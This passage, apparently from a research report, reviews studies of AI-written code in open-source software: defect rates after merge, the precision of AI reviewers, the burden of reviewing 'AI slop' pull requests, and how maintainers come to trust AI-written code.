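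To measure recall, Sashiko's developers took the latest 1,000 kernel fixes marked as correcting an earlier change. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs, according to its documentation. The test included only bugs that human reviewers had missed, so people were bound to score zero, and on this basis the developers suggest that Sashiko's result is in some sense above human level. If 100 patches each contained a bug and reviewers caught 80, the test would cover only the other 20. Sashiko might find 11 of those, but the test wouldn't show how many of the 80 it could have found.

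However, those 20 bugs are the right ones for testing a system that works alongside human reviewers, because everyone else missed them. Finding half of them is a strong result, and newer models may do better. Results vary between runs, so a patch that passes one run might get a justified complaint in the next.

Sashiko's precision is less certain. The developers put false positives "well within 20% range" after a limited manual check, and regard most of those as debatable. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes a disagreement among kernel developers over how to measure it. Andrew Morton, who wants to make Sashiko's reviews mandatory for memory-management patches, cited a rate of about 60% for finding actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was the share of reviews that found at least one real bug, not the share of comments that were correct. A review with one correct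 comment out of five counts as a success by that measure, even though the developer also has to consider the four wrong ones.

A review comment about a bug that isn't real can waste time and also lead to a new bug. A reader's comment at LWN (2026), a news site about Linux, points out that some developers will change the code in response, perhaps to satisfy the reviewer, although people assume they will ignore the false report. The change may introduce a bug. A high detection rate therefore doesn't show that the kernel ends up with fewer bugs unless someone also counts the ones introduced this way.

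Other review tools are more cautious and miss more. On 11 October, Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes a blog, looked up the results of ReviewBench, GitHub's benchmark for such tools. The top entry, a version of Copilot's reviewer, found 26% of the known problems with a precision of 87.8%. Comments from such a tool are therefore worth reading, but a lack of comments is only weak evidence that the code is ready to merge.

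Sashiko's documentation warns that reviews can be expensive but gives no figure. One sample review in March used about 1.8 million input tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for, and reported a single serious issue. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, that review cost about $3.60. Suppose one patch in ten has a bug that human reviewers would miss, and Sashiko finds 53.6% of those bugs. It would catch about five of them in every 100 patches, at roughly $67 each. That is cheap for a kernel bug, but it excludes the time developers spend on incorrect comments.

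## Defects in repositories that use generated code

Benchmarks test a model's first attempts, but projects keep only the code their maintainers accept. To learn how often accepted code has defects, researchers find generated code in public repositories and track what happens to it. Much of the disagreement between their studies comes from how they identify generated code and what they count as a defect.

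### How researchers detect generated code

Researchers mostly rely on traces that tools and developers leave around the code:

| Trace | What it suggests | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's account, or its name as co-author of a commit | An agent took part in this change | People who remove the label or paste code from a chat window |
| A branch name or a line in the pull request | An agent worked on this pull request | The same people |
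| An instruction or settings file | Somebody on the project tried the tool | People who keep their settings on their own computers |
| A saved chat log | A developer asked a model for help | Nearly everyone, since few people publish their chats |
| A commit message that blames a model for a bug | A developer thinks the model caused the fault | Everyone whose faults nobody noticed or blamed on a model |

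Labels on commits are the most direct evidence of AI use. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found labels from 29 AI tools and checked 100 labeled commits by hand. They confirmed 99, and the repository containing the other commit was no longer available. But they relied on the commits' own records, which don't show how much of the code the tool wrote.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined 325 merged pull requests that AIDev, a widely used dataset, attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, a person had made some in 22%, and a person had made all of them in 6%. The rest were unclear.

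Agents' names also cause mistakes, because Claude and Devin are people's first names too. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) searched security fixes for traces of agents and dropped 29 of 498 advisories for this reason.

The last method in the table starts with faults reported in commit messages. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) describes a search for messages that mention a fix, a problem, a cause and one of 17 AI tools, such as "fix bug introduced by Copilot". The search left 914 commits to inspect by hand. This method is good for learning what kinds of mistakes models make, but it can't show how often they make them.

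Undetected AI use tends to make generated and human-written code look more alike than they are, because researchers usually count the generated code they miss as human-written. Suppose generated code has six defects per 1,000 lines and human code has four, a difference of 50%. If half of the code labelled human is really generated, that group will have five defects per 1,000 lines, and the measured difference will shrink to 20%.

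### Before and after, compared with similar projects

Suppose the family-tree project adopts the Cursor editor, and over the next six months its static-analysis warnings rise from 200 to 300. Some of that rise might have happened anyway as the program grew. A researcher therefore finds a similar project that didn't adopt Cursor. Its warnings rose from 400 to 460 over the same months, an increase of 15%. On that trend, the family-tree project would have reached 230 warnings, so the estimated effect of Cursor is:

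300 ÷ 230 − 1 = 30%

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both projects would have followed the same trend without Cursor. If the volunteers adopted Cursor because they were about to start a large rewrite, the estimated effect of Cursor would include warnings caused by the rewrite.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 806 GitHub projects that added Cursor settings files between January 2024 and March 2025. It matched these with 1,380 projects that had the same main programming language and a similar age and history of activity. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) did the same for agents that open pull requests. It separated projects with no earlier trace of AI tools from those that already used an AI editor.

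| Average change after adoption | Cursor (806 projects) | Agents as the first AI tool (401) | Agents after an AI editor (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | No significant change | +36% | No significant change |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | No significant change |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%, not significant |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Complexity here is a score for how hard the code is to follow, and it rises with features such as nested conditions and loops.

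The Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. He et al. estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel out the gain in speed, so they suspect that many developers also grew frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

The 30% rise in warnings came mostly from the projects having more code, since larger programs normally have more warnings. Once He and colleagues accounted for the amount of code, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by about 9%. The rise is therefore weak evidence that each line was worse, although developers still have to maintain the extra code.

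The agent study's comparison groups have a weakness. In projects that already used an AI editor, complexity began rising relative to the matched projects two months before the first agent pull request. Agents can't have caused that early increase, and whatever caused it may have continued afterward.

### A study that found no decline in quality

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, used chat logs that developers had saved in their repositories to compare 608 projects before and after the first logged chat. They then repeated the analysis on 114 of the more established projects. They found no lasting gain in productivity and no broad decline in code quality.

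These productivity results agree with those of the Cursor study. Activity in the 114 established projects rose briefly and then fell. Across all 608 projects, the average number of commits fell from 19.2 to 7.7 a month. However, Fang and colleagues had no matched projects without AI for comparison. Most of their projects were young, and young projects often slow down after a burst of early activity, so the chats may have contributed little to the decline.

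On quality, the two studies measured different things. Fang and colleagues looked at bug fixes, bug reports, changes to tests and the results of automatic checks:

| Average per project | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| Number of commits that fix bugs | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| Share of commits that touch tests | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Share of automatic checks that fail | 29.1% | 27.4% |

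The average number of bug fixes hardly changed. Their share of all commits (first row) rose mostly because developers made fewer commits of other kinds. Models that allowed for trends over time showed no reliable change in any of these measures.

These measures could easily miss a real decline. The typical project had one active contributor and no issues labeled as bugs, either before or after. Someone who works alone on a program with few users may never file a bug report, however many bugs it has. Fang and colleagues also didn't measure warnings or complexity, so both could have risen. Their result is mild evidence that AI use didn't cause an obvious collapse in small projects.

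### Warnings and actual faults

Liu and colleagues ran static analysis before and after each of 302,579 commits labeled as AI-assisted, in 6,299 projects. About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail.

Defects that each count as one issue can differ in severity. One commit by Claude left an unused variable in a PDF program, and a maintainer removed it the next day. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, "cache". The call would have caused an error for any user who ran it, and a maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

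Liu and colleagues found that only 0.5% of the commits introduced what they class as a correctness issue, such as an undefined variable, and 1.7% introduced a possible security issue. Two of them checked 99 issues of all kinds and found that about 14% were false positives. Static analysis also misses most errors of logic. It would not flag a date check that rejects 29 February 2000, because the code is valid but applies the wrong rule. The true share of faulty commits could therefore be well above 0.5%.

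The AI-assisted commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. By the end of the study, 22.7% of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track were still in the code. The study had no comparison group of human commits, so we can't tell from these figures whether people would have done better.

### CodeRabbit's 1.7 times

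CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, reported in December 2025 that AI pull requests contained 1.7 times as many issues as human ones. The figure is widely quoted, including in the paper *VibeGuard* (2026). CodeRabbit compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI help with 150 that didn't, and assumed that people had written the second group without AI.

CodeRabbit's own product found an average of 10.8 issues in each AI pull request and 6.5 in each human one, counting everything from security flaws to inconsistent names and formatting. These are totals per pull request, so longer pull requests will tend to have more. If the AI pull requests were also 1.7 times as long, the number of issues per line would be the same.

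The reviewer comments on code before the merge, when the contributor can still fix it, so the figure does not measure defects in finished software. Some of the comments will also be wrong. The figure is reasonable evidence that one automated reviewer made more comments on AI pull requests. The company sells a remedy for the problem it measured, so it would be better to have the same comparison from someone else.

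### What happens to agents' code after the merge

Another approach is to follow merged lines and see whether anyone changes them. Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025, to test the fear that projects merge agents' code quickly and soon have to replace it. They found that, at any given time, developers were about 17% less likely to change an agent's line than a human's line in the same project.

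That result gives every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues explain this choice with an invented project that merges 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The reformatting affects 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests. When the researchers gave every line equal weight in their real data, the difference between agents and people was no longer significant.

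*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a follow-up, analyzed the same code in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of the analyses than chance would explain. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. In comparisons across projects, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when every line was treated as independent. That number fell to three when the analyses accounted for the fact that one commit can change thousands of lines in a project at once.

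How long code survives is a poor measure of its quality. A line may last because it is correct, because nobody uses it, or because developers are afraid to change it. Bug fixes are more informative, and two studies found more of them in code written by agents.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked code in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers and agents changed lines written by agents about as often overall as lines written by people, but the rate of changes that corrected a problem was 49% higher for agents' lines (interval from 5% to 112%). *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for pull requests that were fixed by a later one within 30 days. Within the same projects, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (interval from 1.10 to 2.39).

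Deciding what counts as a fix is difficult. In their first study, Rahman and colleagues noticed that a search for the security keyword "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", the label that agents add to commits. The mistake raised the apparent share of preventive changes to agents' code from 3.9% to 29.7%. They later applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, and whether agents' code seemed to need more correction depended on how they classified the commits.

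Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a possible fix after 22.9% of agents' merged pull requests, but when people and a language model checked these fixes, they confirmed one for only 4.5% of the pull requests. This result makes it more likely that agents' code needed more fixing than people's, though both intervals allow for a small difference. Agents and people may also have worked on different tasks, even in the same project.

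A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier change, so it is a clearer sign of regret than an ordinary edit. Xia and Miller estimated that agents' lines were reverted at 1.42 times the rate of human lines, but the interval of 0.57 to 3.54 means that agents' code may be reverted less often than human code or more than three times as often.

### Reviewed code and raw output in the same average

All these averages combine code that somebody understood and tested with code that nobody read. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, separates commits by how people worked and counts new Semgrep security warnings per 1,000 lines. Commits by people alone had 0.12, commits that people and agents wrote together had 0.15, and "vibe-coded" commits had 0.47. Vibe coding usually means asking for a result and accepting the code with little inspection.

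The large gap is between vibe coding and all other ways of working, which fits the maintainers' objection to raw output. But developers chose how to work, and those who vibe-code may have less experience or be building riskier kinds of software, which could explain some of the gap. The gap is also in warnings rather than confirmed vulnerabilities.

Xia and Miller found a similar pattern between projects. In projects where the share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, the rate of change to agents' lines, relative to human lines, was about 6% higher. Lack of review may be part of the cause, but the six project characteristics they tested, including this one, explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

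### Vulnerabilities traced to a model

Researchers can also trace a known vulnerability back to whoever introduced it, as Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* does for published security advisories. By 24 March 2026 it had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-generated code, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that an earlier count of 74 was a lower bound, not a ratio. Dividing 78 by 46,831, which gives 0.17%, therefore doesn't measure the share of vulnerabilities that models caused. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be heavily vibe-coded, but most of the AI traces were gone, so the team could confirm that models introduced only about 20 of the vulnerabilities. If models had introduced all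 300, this one project would have raised the total from 74 to about 354.

The count is also growing quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six new cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. More generated code is one likely reason, but people were also reporting far more vulnerabilities of every kind. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories on GitHub from the start of 2026 to 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years.

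An agent's name may also appear in a security advisory because the agent helped with the repair. Segal and colleagues found 448 advisories whose linked commits credited an agent directly. Those commits were connected with fixing the vulnerability, so the advisories should not be counted as flaws that agents caused.

### Why there is no single defect rate

A defect rate for generated code would be a simple fraction:

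defect rate = defects in generated code ÷ amount of generated code

Nobody knows how much of the code in repositories is generated or how many defects that code contains. Researchers can count only the defects that someone has found and the generated code that carries some trace of its origin. They also have to choose whether to count by line, commit or pull request, and how long to wait for defects to appear. The results below are all reasonable measurements, and they range from 0.5% to 28%.

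| Measure | Agents or AI-assisted | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits that add a correctness issue | 0.5% | Not measured | Liu and colleagues |
| Merged pull requests with a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% | Xia and Miller |
| Commits that add any static-analysis issue | 9.1% | Not measured | Liu and colleagues |
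| Lines changed for any reason by the end of 2025 | 28.0% | 34.5% | Rahman and colleagues |

The projects differ too. Half of the Cursor adopters had three contributors or fewer, while Xia and Miller's projects averaged 70 contributors. Xia and Miller also required months of regular activity by agents, which excludes projects that tried an agent and gave up.

The tools changed during the studies. Cursor's agent became its default mode only in February 2025, near the end of the period in which the projects studied by He and colleagues adopted Cursor. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues, followed pull requests from before August 2025. Models have since become much better at writing code that works, and somewhat better at writing secure code, so defect rates are probably lower now than in these studies.

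The second and third rows are closest to what most people mean by a defect rate. They suggest that known faults were uncommon in agents' code merged in 2025 and early 2026, but about one and a half times as frequent as in human code. Both rows exclude pull requests that maintainers refused, which probably contained much of the agents' worst code.

A single project would struggle to produce a better figure for itself, because it would need about 2,500 merged pull requests of each kind to tell a rate of 3.7% from one of 2.3% with the usual statistical confidence.

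## Review burden: repository records and reviewers' accounts

Defect rates for merged code do not include the time maintainers spend on changes they reject, and no public record contains that time. GitHub stores when a pull request arrived, who commented on it and how it ended. A maintainer who reads a patch for an hour and closes it without commenting leaves the same record as one who glances at it for ten seconds. Researchers therefore estimate the review burden from data such as the number of pull requests, the merge rate and the length of discussions, or they ask reviewers directly.

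### A forecast for 294 projects

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, tested whether projects received more pull requests, and merged a smaller share of them, after AI coding tools became common. The title refers to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a server with requests so that it can't answer real users. The researchers took 294 popular projects from a directory that helps newcomers find a first task. They collected 1.2 million pull requests from 2023 to 2025 and 822,000 issues (bug reports and feature requests).

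Their method, called Bayesian structural time series, has four steps:

1. Add up the pull requests that all the projects received each week, and work out the share that maintainers merged.
2. Fit a model to the weeks of 2023 and 2024, so that it captures the usual level and how much the numbers normally vary.
3. Use the model to forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed.
4. Subtract the forecast from the actual numbers, and check whether the gap is larger than normal variation would explain.

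The forecast for 2025 works out at roughly 7,650 pull requests a week. The projects received about 520 a week more than that, or some 27,000 more over the year.

| 2025 compared with the forecast | All contributors | Repeat contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | +520 (+6.8%) | +497 (+6.9%) | +25 (+5.8%) |
| Merge rate | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues opened per week | −8.1% | −12.4% | +4.0%, not significant |
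| Share of issues completed | −3.4% | −8.1% | −10.3% |

The 18.18% is a relative change. The merge rate for one-time contributors was roughly 41%, about nine percentage points below the forecast of roughly 50%. If a review takes as long as before, reviewers now spend about 22% more time per merged change from these contributors.

One-time contributors, defined here as people who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project, sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week. Nearly all the rest came from people who had submitted something at least twice, a group that includes the projects' own maintainers. Maintainers often blame one-time contributors for the large amount of generated code, but the study gives little support to the idea that these contributors caused most of the extra volume. It gives better support to the idea that one-time contributors' pull requests got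 worse, or that maintainers became less willing to accept them.

### How much the forecast can show

The calculation shows that 2025 differed from the previous two years, but not why. The Cursor study compared adopters with similar projects that hadn't adopted the tool. Afroz and colleagues had no such comparison group and couldn't see which pull requests contained generated code. GitHub was growing anyway, and some developers in their sources thought a poor job market was pushing people to collect contributions for their résumés. The 6.8% includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025.

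The cut-off at the start of 2025 is a convenience too, because developers adopted the tools gradually. Many already used ChatGPT or Copilot in 2023 and 2024, so the forecast reflects some generated code. The researchers also removed accounts whose names contained markers such as "[bot]", which probably excluded pull requests that coding agents opened from their own accounts. Both choices would make the effect of generated code look smaller than it was.

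To check their method, the researchers ran placebo tests that pretended the change had come in January 2024, in which a sound method should show no effect. They found no significant effect on pull requests but did find one on issues, so the number of issues was already shifting before 2025 and the results for issues deserve little weight. They describe these tests only for the overall figures, so their most striking result, the 18.18%, lacks this check.

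The merge rates are also slightly inconsistent. The overall rate fell by less than the rate for either group, which can't happen if the mix of contributors stays the same, and the mix hardly changed. This is probably because the researchers forecast each series separately, so the forecasts don't have to add up. Given the drops in the two groups, the overall rate should have fallen by about three percentage points. The reported drop is only 1.06 points, which is best read as a small decline of uncertain size. The nine-point drop for one-off contributions is harder to attribute to the forecasting method, and it is fairly good evidence that maintainers accepted a smaller share of these contributions in 2025. AI is plausibly the main reason, but the study can't confirm that.

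### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Another approach is to count only the pull requests that maintainers identified as low-value AI output. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with a title or label containing words such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from July 2024 to July 2026.

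These pull requests came from only 76 of the 10,000 projects, and half of the 76 had fewer than five. Two projects accounted for about 42% of the total. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. The 454 at Transformers came from 298 different people, so they were not the work of a single spammer.

The monthly count rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and a peak of 342 in May, then stayed above 320 through July. The forecast study ended in December 2025, so if this growth is real, its 6.8% figure is probably too low for 2026.

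The flagged pull requests were mostly small, with a median of 37 changed lines in two files. Maintainers merged 11 of them, and the median time to close an unmerged one was about six and a half hours. The low merge rate is weak evidence about generated code in general, because maintainers usually apply such a label to something they have decided to refuse. The quick closing suggests that many of these pull requests individually took little time to review, although a maintainer could have spent anywhere from a minute to several hours reading one before closing it.

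Contributors disclosed their use of AI from the start in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% they did so after a maintainer asked. These figures cover only labelled cases, so they aren't the disclosure rate for generated code as a whole. A contributor who discloses AI use and has tested the change properly may never get the label, and in a project that bans AI, a submission may get the label because the contributor honestly disclosed using it.

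Raskin and colleagues also recorded why maintainers had flagged or closed each pull request. A pull request could have several reasons, and the most common ones were:

| Maintainers' reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| It broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 |
| It looked AI-generated | 117 |
| The change was pointless | 92 |
| It broke other contribution rules | 88 |
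| The author's profile, such as a new account sending many pull requests | 82 |
| It duplicated another open pull request | 76 |
| It lacked evidence of testing | 67 |
| The fix was wrong | 64 |

The researchers write that most of the pull requests received no reason, but they list only 439 in that category, about a quarter of the total. Of those, 339 were in Transformers or Click. The researchers suggest that maintainers who have processed many such submissions may be too tired to explain. That would fit these two projects, which had the most to process, though a project may also have decided that replying encourages more submissions.

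Several of the reasons would also apply to code that a person wrote by hand. Others depend on project knowledge that neither a model nor a newcomer is likely to have, such as whether someone else is already working on the fix. 117 pull requests got the label on appearance alone, so some of their authors may have written the code themselves. Only 4.1% of authors protested, but a newcomer who feels insulted may leave without protesting.

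### Why the labels are a poor count

The number of low-value generated pull requests is at least 1,786 and probably much higher. Most maintainers can close one without labeling it, and a search for labels will then miss it. Others use words the search doesn't cover, or delete the pull request. Seven of the pull requests in the study disappeared between the researchers' search and their closer reading.

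The count also depends on how widely people use the word "slop". Suppose the family-tree project receives five worthless generated pull requests a month throughout 2025 and 2026. In May 2026, one of its maintainers sees another project use a "slop" label and adopts it. The project's count jumps from zero to five a month, although its workload hasn't changed. "AI slop" was a rare phrase in 2024, and Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025. Part of the rise from 13 to 342 a month must come from the spread of the word. Raskin and colleagues recognize this and treat the trend as a correlation.

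For the same reason, 76 out of 10,000 is the share of projects in which somebody cared enough to label at least one pull request with a term the researchers searched for, not the share with a problem. The study is most useful for what it shows about the projects that do label. A few of them had hundreds of labeled pull requests, and most had a handful.

### Longer discussions of agents' code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when an AI agent wrote the code than when a person did.

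Some of the extra rounds that Zhong and colleagues counted were probably reviewers directing the agent, so they don't necessarily mean that the code was worse. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) sorted human comments by purpose. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Directing the agent is more a contributor's work than a reviewer's, but it still takes the reviewer's time.

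The estimate also rests on only 6,519 conversations in which people reviewed agents' pull requests, compared with 116,874 in which they reviewed other people's. Zhong and colleagues classified pull requests by the account that opened them, so generated code that someone submitted under their own name counted as human, which probably narrowed the difference. The number of rounds also doesn't measure how long a review takes. An agent may answer in two minutes, while a volunteer may take a week, after which the reviewer has to remember what the discussion was about.

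Review tools have so far replaced only part of this work. In the same projects, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI reviewers made and 56.5% of those from people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) likewise found that maintainers merged 45% of agents' pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. But people may choose to review the pull requests that already look promising, so the difference doesn't show what human review would have done for the others.

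### Pull requests that nobody visibly reviewed

Many agents' pull requests get no review at all. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 of them in projects with at least 100 stars, and found no recorded review for 61%. AI tools alone had reviewed many of the others, so 84% had no visible human reviewer. These figures sound alarming until they are set beside the figures for people's pull requests in the same projects:

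| Pull requests | No recorded review | No visible human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects (33,596) | 61% | 84% |
| By agents, in projects with both kinds (9,616) | 29% | 70% |
| By people, in the same projects (5,574) | 35% | 69% |

Within the same projects, people's pull requests were about as likely as agents' to lack a human reviewer. The very high figure for agents comes largely from the kind of project that uses them. Many may be one-person projects, where only the developer directing the agent could review its work.

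A maintainer can read a patch closely and merge it without leaving a comment, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed it. The 84% could include code that the model's user had read, understood and tested, as well as model output that went into the project unchecked.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. It counts a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it. The typical review rate was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others, but the gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally. A few people who submit very large numbers of AI-assisted pull requests and get few reviews lower the average. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to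 below 30%.

Maintainers who merge code without reviewing it spend no time on review that day, but they leave the work to whoever later has to understand or repair the code. That work won't appear in any measure of review burden, so a project could seem to be coping well because its maintainers had stopped reading submissions.

### What 239 reviewers said

The records can't show why a reviewer puts off one pull request and opens another. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. (This is a different team from the Rahman and colleagues who tracked how long merged lines survived.) To recruit respondents, the survey team collected 516 email addresses of people who had commented on pull requests in projects known to receive code from agents, and another 3,357 from established projects, including 133 projects run by the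 Apache Software Foundation. They also advertised on LinkedIn.

The respondents came from 31 countries, and 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they considered mostly AI-written. The number of respondents was only about 6% of the number of email addresses, and people with strong feelings about generated code were probably more likely to answer. The survey is therefore better evidence of how reviewers reason than of how many hold each opinion.

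About 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% described the increase as moderate or significant. When asked about low-effort generated pull requests from newcomers, 26% called them a major problem and another 35% a minor one.

The survey also asked respondents to imagine a change that had passed the automatic tests. They rated how likely they were to accept it without asking for more explanation, first if a person had written it and then if AI had:

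| Type of change | Likely to accept a person's | Likely to accept AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Added tests | 79% | 62% |
| Reorganizing code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Making code faster | 23% | 12% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The gap is largest for reorganized code. A contributor who submits it is promising that nothing else will change, which tests can't fully check. When a person wrote the change, reviewers seem willing to rely partly on that person's word.

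Rahman and colleagues warn that these gaps are upper limits. The question about people always came first, which encourages respondents to contrast the two, and the question about AI put more emphasis on human explanation. Most respondents would still accept a simple cleanup written by AI, and few would approve security code from a person or an AI without scrutiny, so the type of change mattered more than who or what wrote it.

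Before starting on an AI-written pull request, 67% of respondents wanted the tests to pass, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Common reasons for putting off a review were a vague, generic description (65%), a very large change that the author hadn't divided into parts (51%), and a change in behavior without tests (51%). Only 13% said they now reviewed AI-written pull requests last.

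When judging newcomers, respondents gave the most weight to what the person did during the review. A professional reply to the first feedback mattered strongly to 82% of respondents, and evidence of testing to 81%. An active GitHub profile mattered strongly to 23%, perhaps because people can now fill a profile with generated contributions. If respondents suspected that a newcomer had sent AI output and would soon disappear, 56% would ask the person to show that they understood the change.

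Several respondents said they put effort into a review in return for the contributor's effort. One complained of submissions where AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Another said they would show care if contributors did. In 45% of the 128 usable answers on this point, respondents described reviewing prompt-only code as a kind of audit and had little interest in teaching the author. Maintainers who used to explain things to beginners may therefore save their explanations for contributors whose effort they can see.

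### Less trust, and different evidence

The same 239 people answered questions about trust for a companion paper, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Of them, 65% had less initial trust in AI-written code than in a person's, 24% trusted both equally and 11% trusted the AI's more. The gap varied little with experience.

Reviewers also wanted different evidence before approving AI-written code. For a person's code, 41% said tests of the risky behavior most often convinced them, and 29% relied on thinking through the critical cases themselves. For AI-written code, 24% named the tests and 55% their own reasoning. This makes sense if a model also wrote the tests, since it could have made the same mistake in the code and the tests. If its code never counts years ending in 00 as leap years, for example, its tests might well check for that same wrong result.

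The change adds a lot of work, because running a test takes seconds, while thinking through every critical case may take an afternoon. When AI had written the code, respondents ranked running it themselves noticeably higher among their uses of time and reading the description lower. About 21% said they would rewrite some of the difficult logic as a check, compared with 11% for code written by a person.

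They were also less willing to accept uncertainty about AI-written code. The survey described a part of a change that was probably right but that they couldn't verify in the time available. If the code was AI-written, 44% would block the change until somebody had resolved the question, compared with 19% if a person had written it.

Two experiments suggest that reviewers may overstate how much stricter they are with AI-written code. The companion paper describes one in which Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers proposed code changes labeled as the work of either a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on which changes the developers accepted, but complicated code made them more likely to accept wrong ones. In an earlier experiment with 37 students, a machine label slightly reduced acceptance. These short exercises can't reproduce a real project, where the reviewer may know the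 author and expect an answer to questions.

### Complaints on Reddit and Hacker News

The angriest accounts come from the 1,154 posts that Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) collected for *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*. On two days in September 2025, they searched three Reddit forums for programmers and the discussion site Hacker News for the exact phrase "ai slop". They kept 15 sets of posts and left out one Reddit thread because it was about using AI successfully.

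In the posts, reviewers resented being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". One asked colleagues whether they knew what their code did, learned that they didn't, and refused the pull request. Another suspected that a comment was AI-written but couldn't prove it. Many complaints came from inside companies, where a manager had told everyone to use the tools, so a reviewer couldn't simply close the pull request.

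The most common topic, in 256 posts, was the incentives behind the submissions, such as activity charts, bounties and pressure from employers. Another 226 posts proposed or described remedies, such as refusing pull requests of more than 500 lines or making authors review their own code first. Baltes and colleagues used Claude Code to sort the posts into topics, and one of them then checked every label and changed 234.

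Afroz and colleagues heard a related complaint from volunteers who mentor newcomers to open source. Mentors used to enjoy reviewing beginners' patches, including the mistakes, because these showed what a beginner had misunderstood. One wrote that reviewing now felt like "free work for robots". Pull request counts don't measure this loss of enjoyment, which may matter a good deal to volunteers who review code partly because they like teaching.

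### How a small average can hide a heavy load

Repository records and reviewers' accounts both indicate that pull requests increased, that contributors without a history in the project now have a harder time, and that reviewing an agent's code often takes more back-and-forth. They are less consistent on how maintainers treat suspected AI output. Only 13% of the survey's respondents would close a newcomer's pull request because it seemed to be unmodified model output, yet maintainers in the label study closed such pull requests within hours, often without giving a reason. Respondents may have wanted to sound fair, and it is also harder to stay patient after receiving hundreds of these pull requests.

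In the survey, 78% of reviewers reported an increase, while the forecast study found only 6.8% more pull requests. These figures would be compatible even if they covered the same months, because the first is a share of reviewers and the second is the growth in pull requests. The survey is also more recent and covers a longer period, which explains some of the difference.

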